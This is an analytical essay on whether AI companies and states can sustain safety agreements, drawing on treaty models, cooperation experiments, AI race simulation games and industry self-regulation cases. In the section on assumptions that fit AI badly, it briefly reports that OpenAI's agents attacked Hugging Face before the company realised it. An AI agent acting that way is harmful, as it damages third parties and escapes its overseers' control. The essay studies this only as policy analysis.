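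This result gives little support to most of the pledges AI companies have made. In the model, joining is voluntary but the penalties are real, so the arrangement is closer to a contract than to a declaration. By contrast, companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework mostly suffered some bad publicity.

The 30% row is also troubling because the baseline model, which *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced, assumes that a disaster harms only the unsafe team, although a supplement discusses wider harm. A 30% chance of failure might be acceptable for a start-up risking its investors' money, but if the disaster were a pandemic, it would make no sense to call a ban on such risks over-regulation.

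### Why so few states join a treaty

A treaty among many states raises a different problem, because a state can decline to join. No court can make it join, and courts can do little even against states that have joined. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, explains that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can make the offender appear or accept the punishment. An agreement therefore has to be in each state's interest.

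Barrett worked out how many states would join an agreement. Suppose there are ten identical states. Holding back costs a state 1 and gives every state, itself included, 0.4. A state that held back alone would lose 0.6, so none does. If all ten hold back, each gains ten times 0.4 minus 1, or 3.

Suppose that states that sign a treaty together choose what is best for the group and always keep their word. In a coalition of two, each member would get 0.8 at a cost of 1, so cooperating wouldn't be worthwhile. With three members, each would get 1.2 at the same cost, which is just worthwhile. The size of the smallest worthwhile coalition is the first whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here, 1/0.4 is 2.5, so the coalition needs three members.

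| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | The other two give up, and the leaver gets 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | The other three continue, and the leaver gets 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | – | The other nine continue, and the leaver gets 3.6 |

Only the coalition of three is stable. No member wants to leave because the treaty would then collapse, and no outsider wants to join because that would cut its payoff from 1.2 to 0.6. The ten states together get 9 when they could have had 30, and most of the 9 goes to the seven that did nothing.

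The treaty attracts fewer members when full membership would be worth more. If each state that held back gave every state a benefit of only 0.11, all ten would join, since 1/0.11 is just over nine, but their total gain would be only 1. If the benefit were 0.6, full membership would be worth 50, but only two would join. Other models of climate treaties also predict few members, and Harstad reports a maximum of three in a standard version.

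In these models, a treaty can fail even though its signatories keep every promise, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty is working. The states with the most to give up may have stayed out, or the members may have promised only what they would have done anyway.

### Minimums and clubs

A minimum participation clause seems to solve the problem. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten states join, each state chooses between a payoff of 3 with the treaty and 0 without it, so all of them join.

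But suppose nine states have signed and the tenth refuses. Under the clause, the nine should give up, but they would be tempted to drop the clause because going ahead without the tenth would give each of them nine times 0.4 minus 1, or 2.6. The tenth state knows this and stays out to get 3.6. The others can reason the same way, so the treaty shrinks back towards three members.

Real treaties usually end up with more members than their minimum participation clauses require. Barrett concludes that most such clauses probably coordinate states rather than deter free riders. They assure a willing state that it won't have to act alone, which is what players in a stag hunt need. The Council of Europe's requirement of five ratifications might provide this assurance for its AI convention, but it gives a sixth state no reason to join.

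To change that, members have to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't join. He tested this in a model of 15 regions with real trade and emissions data. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton, all high-income countries take part, and the United States is deciding whether to join them:

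| Tariff on outsiders | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year |
| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year |

In William Nordhaus's model of climate clubs, none of the 15 regions joined without a tariff on outsiders, at any carbon price he tried. Tariffs also avoid the weakness Barrett found in other threats. A country that imposes a small tariff usually gains from it, so it has little reason to let outsiders off. Barrett credits trade sanctions with deterring free riders under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals.

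Suppose each member in the ten-state example imposes a penalty that lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.1. Apart from the penalties, joining lowers a state's payoff by a net 0.6, so another state will join once the club has seven members, and then the rest will follow. With fewer than six members, the penalties are too small to attract anyone. The penalties therefore turn much of the free-riding problem into a stag hunt, in which the difficulty is getting to seven members. A minimum participation clause could help by letting states sign without being bound until enough others have signed.

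Nordhaus assumed, however, that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own. At a carbon price of $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring in every region, because cutting emissions cost some of them more than the penalty did. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) used a more detailed trade model and found that such a club could achieve 33% to 68% of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would. Border taxes that did not depend on whether a country had joined achieved only 3.4%.

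An AI safety club could restrict outsiders' access to its markets or to chips. Pax Silica is a similar club for secure supply chains. Both penalties are harder to sustain than a small tariff. A country that bans a leading model deprives its own businesses of it, and a country that withholds chips loses the sales. China's threat of countermeasures against the latest American chip rules also suggests outsiders would retaliate. If a state believes AI will determine which country dominates the century, a penalty the size of an ordinary tariff is unlikely to change its mind.

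### Assumptions that fit AI badly

Barrett's model has ten identical states, but the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so the number of states is less of a problem. When Nordhaus allowed for countries of different sizes, stable coalitions paired the largest with the second largest. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, but they would still face the repeated dilemma, in which cooperation depends on how well each side can detect violations and how much it values future benefits.

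In Barrett's model, each state that joins the treaty also adds the same benefit. That suits carbon emissions, where every ton counts equally, but one careless AI developer might cause a disaster however careful the others are. Suppose that holding back helps only if all ten states do it. Nine would then gain nothing by holding back without the tenth, so their threat to abandon the treaty would be credible, and a clause requiring all ten to join could work. But one state that doubted the danger, or hid a data centre, could ruin the agreement. Anthropic argued similarly in February that pausing alone might not make the world safer.

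The repeated game offers the same payoffs in every round, so a victim of cheating can always respond. In AI, however, an advantage may accumulate. By the time rivals discovered that a developer had trained secretly for a year, it might be so far ahead that their racing would no longer hurt it much. Racing is also a poor punishment if it is dangerous, because it exposes everyone, including the punishers, to the risk they were trying to avoid. Restricting the cheater's access to customers or chips would be safer.

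In the repeated game, each party also knows whether it is cheating, whereas OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under a strategy that punishes the first breach forever, such an accident would end cooperation. A sensible agreement would distinguish between a breach that a company reports promptly and one that others discover, because prompt reporting is some evidence that the company is still trying to cooperate.

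Payoffs can also change. The attack on Hugging Face changed what several companies believed about the danger, and they slowed some of their work without any new penalty. None of these models includes this kind of learning, so cooperation may be more likely than they suggest.

The treaty models describe states, and Barrett warns against applying his to companies without care, because companies can be in a better or worse position than states. They can sign a contract that a court can enforce if the law allows them to cooperate, but if competition law forbids it, they may be unable to negotiate openly at all. AI companies that want to slow down together could be in either position, depending on what their governments permit.

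## What experiments and simulation games show about cooperation

Game theorists usually assume that players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff. Real people are sometimes more generous than that, and sometimes fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them. Researchers have tested this by having people play games for money, mostly to study cooperation on climate change. Experiments about AI are more recent, and there are fewer of them.

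### Paying to avoid a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each member of a six-person group. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money, and the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version of the game.

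At 90%, about half of the groups reached the target. At the lower probabilities, groups generally failed.

Some of those failures made financial sense. A player who paid an equal share gave €20 and kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So groups facing a 10% risk had no financial reason to fill the fund. The failures at a 90% risk are more worrying, because about half of the groups missed the target even though reaching it would have left players with more money.

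In a similar game, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they helped the other players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and compared it with one in which players started with between €20 and €60. The unequal groups did not share the effort fairly. Countries' shares of AI computing power are far more unequal than these starting amounts.

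### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Each chip contributed paid every member €0.05. If the group contributed too few, everyone lost a larger sum, taken partly from a separate €20 that they couldn't spend on chips. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

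Ten groups played each of four versions of the game. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined its value after the players had contributed.

| Version | Chips needed | Loss per player | Average pledge | Average contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 150 | €15 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 150 | €10–20 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
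| Threshold uncertain | 100–200 | €15 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 100–200 | €10–20 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose the group needs 150 chips and nine players give 15 each. Giving the last 15 chips would cost the tenth player €6 and earn her €0.75, so she would pay €5.25 to avoid losing €15. Paying would still be worthwhile if the loss were only €10, which is why uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation.

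If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it, plus the usual €0.05, but an expensive chip costs her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. If they all gave everything, each would finish with €30, compared with an average of €16 if nobody gave anything. But each player does better by keeping her expensive chips, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

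When the players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Two of the 200 gave much less, and each caused their group to fail. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five players gave less than they had pledged. Many had used their proposals to try to get others to contribute.

With these stakes, narrowing the range in which the threshold might lie from 100 chips to about 15 would be enough for an expensive chip to pay for itself. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation depends on such a dividing line, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line they had predicted. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that uncertainty about the real climate threshold could never become small enough.

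AI may be a harder case. Some companies' frameworks set capability thresholds, but nobody knows at what score a disaster becomes likely, whereas the students at least knew the odds. Agreeing on a limit would help by making breaches easier to see. But a limit chosen by negotiators would not work like the students' known threshold, because a developer would know it could go slightly over without setting off a disaster.

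### Grading each other's pledges

Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, countries choose their own pledges and then review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested whether such reviews make people give more. In the experiment, 195 students played in groups of five, and each player had five cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. Each group had to reach an uncertain threshold of contributions to avoid losing €20 per player. The loss was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100 chips.

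In three of the four versions, players graded each other from 1 to 6, as German schools do. They did so after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

Reviews raised the groups' targets and, less clearly, their pledges, but had much less effect on contributions. Groups graded at the end differed most, giving 19% more than groups without a review. Their average risk of the loss was 62% instead of 84%. This effect would be valuable if it is real, but the statistical evidence for it is weak (p = 0.11). With only about ten groups per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

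Free riders mattered more to a group's success than grades did. Only one of the 11 most successful groups had a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, while the six worst groups averaged 1.7 such players. When the other players saw these low contributions, they cut their own in the second stage. On a scale where 1 was the best grade, players also graded themselves generously at the end, giving themselves an average of 2.4 but receiving 3.6 from the rest of the group.

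The AI Safety Index resembles the grading at the end of the experiment. The experiment may understate what the index can do, because the students played only once for real money, while AI companies will be graded again and a bad grade could put off recruits or customers. But the students knew exactly what everyone had given, whereas the index's reviewers rely heavily on what companies disclose.

The details of the procedure may also matter. In a laboratory test of a different version of pledge and review, one modelled by Harstad, groups did better with the procedure in every setting. So it is too early to conclude that reviews only make people promise more.

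### Making free riders pay

The grades in that experiment carried no penalty. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players fine each other in a series of experiments that began with *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Players also paid to impose a fine, so a purely selfish player who would never meet the offender again had no reason to impose one.

Many players punished free riders. In one version, groups played six rounds without fines and then six with them. Contributions fell during the first six rounds, then rose quickly towards the maximum once players could fine each other. This happened even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so a punisher could not benefit if the offender later behaved better.

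This is encouraging for voluntary agreements, because no outside authority imposed the fines. But the players could see who had given too little, and they gave up little by imposing a fine compared with what a government would risk by cutting off a rival's chips or banning its models.

Trade penalties are a less certain remedy. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) found that linking cooperation on a common problem to cooperation on trade could help or hurt, depending on how much the players stood to gain from each. If the threat to withhold trade doesn't work, they may lose the trade as well.

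### Experiments about AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which players recruited online competed in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's last choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and it fell only on the company that took it.

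The finding that players who had fallen behind made more unsafe choices is plausible, but a player may fall behind because the rival has been cutting corners. Some of the unsafe choices could therefore be retaliation rather than an attempt to catch up. The difference matters for policy because an inspector who showed that the rival was being careful might prevent retaliation, but would do little to stop a company desperate to catch up from taking risks.

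In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a laboratory study, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Cooperation with the chatbot rose from 49% to 84% when players could chat with it once before starting. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With communication, people cooperated as much with the chatbot as with another person, although they tended to reciprocate a human partner's behaviour and to cooperate with the chatbot whatever it did.

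This suggests that a short non-binding exchange can greatly increase cooperation. But the chatbot started out cooperative and rarely cheated first, so the players had an unusually reliable partner. The result provides little evidence about talking to a rival who intends to cheat.

### The Intelligence Rising games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about a race to build very powerful AI. It has no control group, but its players face a much richer situation than students buying chips do. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In it, a team chooses up to two policy actions and what AI research to do, and can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often by rolling dice.

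*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Four games were for AI companies, seven were for think tanks or NGOs, and others were for insurers, students and academics. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance.

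In the simulation games, companies almost always raced when research was public. They often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party tried to break the agreement.

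No team postponed the release of its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. Real companies have been more cautious so far. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, but that model was presumably far less powerful than the ones at the end of the game. The facilitators also saw governments act firmly on safety and then turn to other goals. They warned in 2024 that real governments might do the same, and the Paris summit a few months later fits that warning well.

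The rules probably produced some of these patterns. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each one whether it would comply or try to defect, which suggests cheating to players who might not have considered it. The game also ends soon after somebody builds the most advanced AI, so a team that cheats on the last turn faces no later consequences.

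Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other problems. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had discussed their impressions over the years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the finding that China behaved responsibly in the games is mainly evidence of how Westerners imagine China.

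Nobody postponed a release, even though the facilitators openly offered that choice and many players already worried about AI risk. This is hard to attribute to the rules, but the pressure to win may explain it. Still, such decisions are easier to make in an afternoon game than in the real world.

### From students to states

The most consistent finding is that people promise more than they deliver when they can gain by breaking the promise. This happened in both experiments that measured pledges under uncertain thresholds, and in the treaties made in the Intelligence Rising game, where the stakes and players were very different. Several designs also show that communication helps people cooperate, and that one or two determined free riders can ruin a small group's efforts.

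Other findings have narrower support. The same two researchers ran both main tests of threshold uncertainty, although the effect was very large and matched their predictions. The evidence linking falling behind to taking risks comes from a single online experiment. The evidence on public reviews is mixed.

Students risking €15 or €20 are poor stand-ins for governments. A state has advisers, voters and decades of dealings with the other side, which might make it more reliable than a stranger in a laboratory, but it may also bargain harder. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players each and found that extortionate strategies dominated.

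These studies came out of climate research, but Barrett and Dannenberg never mentioned the climate to their players, so their results should apply to other dangers with the same structure. However, generous players in their games could make up for a free rider by buying more chips, while careful AI developers may be unable to make up for one careless rival.

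## What other industries and treaties show

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and governments have made promises to one another for decades, and they have far more at stake than the students who bought poker chips. The evidence from these promises is harder to interpret than an experiment, because nobody can rerun history without a particular treaty. But it includes ten years of pollution records from thousands of factories, and a secret weapons programme that broke a treaty for most of the treaty's first two decades.

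### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful company could do little about this alone. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

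Members had to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

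King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They could do this because American plants above a certain size must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, whether or not they belong to any programme. They used reports from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, for 1987 to 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release each year, and scored every plant on how far it was above or below that level.

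Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to be members, which makes sense because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But companies whose plants were dirtier than similar plants elsewhere were also more likely to be members.

Toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the industry, but members contributed less to this than non-members did. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

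Members also improved more slowly than non-members when King and Lenox compared plants of similar size and type. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at companies that joined or left during the period and compared each company's improvement as a member with its improvement as a non-member. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made its members worse, though more confident that it had not made them better.

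Their explanation is that membership could act as a "smoke screen". A company under pressure from neighbours or regulators joins, gains some respectability, and can then put less effort into cutting pollution because outsiders find it harder to tell good members from bad ones. More innocently, members may have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start, and may have improved in ways the data don't cover, such as preventing worker accidents.

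King and Lenox think the lack of sanctions was the main problem. Competition law, which often limits how far rivals can punish each other, partly constrained the trade association. Their study can't prove that sanctions would have helped, because there was no stricter version of Responsible Care to compare. The industry did eventually change the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included "third-party verification". King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had played a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

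### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in 1979. A presidential commission decided that meeting the regulator's requirements was not enough and that the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence", as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recounted in 1991. The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident. It puts pressure on a badly run plant in several steps:

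1. INPO inspects the plant with a team that includes experienced staff from other operators, then gives it a numerical grade.
2. INPO briefs the operator's chief executive in confidence and checks later whether the company has fixed the problems.
3. Once a year, in a closed session, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.
4. A poor grade can affect what the operator pays for insurance.
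5. If the operator still resists, INPO can share its assessment with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut the plant down.

Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the closed session, and every chief executive attends the annual conference, according to slides by Michael Wallace, a nuclear industry executive. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists grades, confidentiality, industry pressure and insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account. INPO has seldom needed the last step, revealing an assessment to the regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that one of those cases ended in a shutdown order.

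The embarrassment works partly because the operators depend on one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all the operators also have to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's liability insurance will cover. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the regulator, argues that this made the operators insure each other, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. His account is partisan, but the industry's insurer does work alongside INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive names the insurer among the organisations that helped the industry improve.

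Chief executives see the rankings but the public doesn't. This probably makes plant managers more candid with inspectors, because an admission won't appear in the newspapers. But outsiders have to trust INPO and the regulator, and the two work closely together. They jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), in which the United States accounts for its nuclear safety to other countries.

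Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and American plants have run much more reliably since the 1970s. But every operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which could explain some of the improvement. The case for INPO therefore rests more on a convincing account of how it works than on a measured effect.

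Rees noted that INPO also had unusual advantages. It dealt with few companies; an account published by the NRC lists 27 members. Government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost few customers by teaching its methods to another company. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission asked whether oil companies could create something like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Oil companies and AI companies compete much more directly than INPO's members.

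### Whether outside audits are enough

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 1996, falls between these two programmes. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures and sets no limit on pollution. A facility reviews its practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities, and corrects the problems it finds. But ISO strongly encourages facilities to have an outside auditor certify that they meet the standard, although they may declare themselves compliant. Setting up the system and having it audited costs between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, which might deter a company that only wants the certificate.

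Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied about 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking government rules. They controlled for each facility's past record and for the possibility that better-run facilities were more likely to seek certification. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), which covered more than 3,000 facilities, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than others did.

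They suspect that audits deter managers who would knowingly break the rules, while the management system helps those who don't know what the rules require, but they had no direct evidence for either explanation. In *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu cite four studies that found no benefit from certification, including one that King and Lenox co-wrote. The paper also raises the possibility that heavy polluters get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections, the same worry as with Responsible Care.

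The evidence suggests that outside audits can help but is too mixed to show that they usually do. The contrast with Responsible Care is also imperfect because the studies cover different industries and periods, and one measures lawbreaking rather than pollution. Certification also leaves much to the auditor's judgment. An AI company could pass an audit of its procedures and still have dangerous models if the procedures were the wrong ones.

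### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that worked. It restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. These include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The treaty has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

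Trade was one of three reasons that joining was attractive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later agreed to stop exporting CFCs to them and to ban imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that exported refrigerators and stayed out could at first still sell to other outsiders, but it lost customers and suppliers as more countries joined. The bans also stopped manufacturers from avoiding the limits by moving to a country without them. This kind of club does well in treaty models because staying out becomes more expensive as membership grows.

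Trade bans alone might have seemed like a way for rich countries to punish poor ones that wanted refrigerators. The treaty therefore gave developing countries with low consumption ten more years to make their cuts. In 1990, members also created a fund, financed by richer countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. A factory in India, for example, could apply for help with the added cost of converting its equipment from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such funding.

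The third reason was that substitutes were being developed. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Consumers could keep their refrigerators, and companies now stood to gain from limits they had resisted. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

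It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, because they operated together. The United States also expected a CFC phase-out to prevent so many cases of skin cancer that it was worthwhile for the country even before any other country acted. If the economics had been less favourable, the same trade bans might have been too weak, or members might never have agreed to them.

Members could also detect cheating, because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists measure them around the world. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose for about five years before researchers reported the increase in 2018. Other researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

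### The ban that the Soviet Union ignored

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, but it was also expanding a secret biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research.

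The Biological Weapons Convention made violations easy to hide. It allows members to keep dangerous germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a laboratory that grows anthrax may be making a vaccine, and an inspector might need to see its records to tell. But the treaty did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

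In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. A senior scientist from the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

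Better inspections would have made such a programme harder to run, though they might not have exposed it. They might also have reassured the Soviet side. Some people in the programme later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too, and the United States had no agreed way to show that it wasn't. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

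The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection body. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a paper on the companies that sell made-to-order genetic material, argues that the convention already gives governments a legal basis for requiring these companies to screen their orders. But it predicts that agreement on new or wider duties will be difficult.

The lack of verification certainly helped the Soviet Union hide the programme, but it may not be the only reason for the failure, because the two treaties differ in many other ways. Few governments wanted CFCs for military use. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers considered them of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, so the United States gave up something it didn't much want. Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. Even when inspectors reveal that a government is cheating,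 someone still has to make it stop.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Two treaties are too few to tell whether treaties generally work. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected all the statistical studies they could find of treaties between more than two countries. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine them, according to his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and some accounts of the review mistakenly say that it analysed that many.

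| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
| Environment | No significant effect |
| Human rights | No significant effect |
| Humanitarian crises | No significant effect |
| Maritime issues | No significant effect |
| Security | No significant effect |

The researchers also compared four features that might make governments keep their commitments: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. They counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or similar body could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of the four linked to better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, therefore advise governments that treaties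 in other areas are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement.

This is bad news for most AI agreements, which offer transparency at best. The team's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the team planned to compare fields and enforcement mechanisms before seeing the results. This gives the finding some weight, because the team is less likely to have searched through many comparisons until one looked impressive.

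But the evidence doesn't fully support the advice. "No significant effect" can mean that a treaty failed or that the studies were too few or too poor to detect its success, as Poirier and Hoffman partly acknowledge. An average for a whole field is also a poor guide to how well its best treaty works. Some environmental treaties require almost nothing, and a government drafting a treaty today could copy the Montreal Protocol instead.

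Treaties with penalties may also have better results because governments agree to penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. If so, the results would be better even if nobody ever imposed a penalty. A formal enforcement clause made no difference in trade treaties, perhaps because countries often gain directly from following these treaties and can respond to a breach with tariffs of their own.

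Two other findings might encourage AI diplomats. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects, perhaps because a text that has to satisfy everyone is weaker. Studies that measured a treaty's effect soon after it was signed also found larger effects than those that measured it once the treaty had legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how officials behave. If so, a non-binding meeting could do some good, but the effect might fade, as interest in AI safety did between the Seoul and Paris summits.

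### Who signs, and why it distorts the evidence

Suppose ten countries sign a treaty against torture and ten others don't, and a year later the signatories torture fewer prisoners. The treaty may have changed them, or it may have attracted governments that had already decided to stop. The second possibility is called selection bias, and in studies of treaties it usually makes a treaty look more effective than it is.

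Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, showed how large the problem could be. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. They added a variable to each analysis for membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT. Membership should rarely have mattered, though chance alone would produce nine or ten significant results with the test they used.

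They got more than three times as many, in 34% of the analyses. Membership seemed to reduce torture and to lengthen lives by about 2%. They then tested a treaty on trade in endangered species, which seemed to cut the probability of political instability by 43%. The usual statistical remedies did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

This matters for the review by Hoffman and colleagues, whose analysis can't be more reliable than the studies in it. One of its more striking results was that the GATT reduced child labour. That might be true, since trade can make families richer, but Chaudoin and colleagues gave readers reason to distrust results of this sort. Their study left out trade itself as an outcome, so it doesn't show that the WTO fails to increase trade. And if selection mostly makes treaties look more effective than they are, the lack of any clear effect in the other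 five fields is harder to dismiss.

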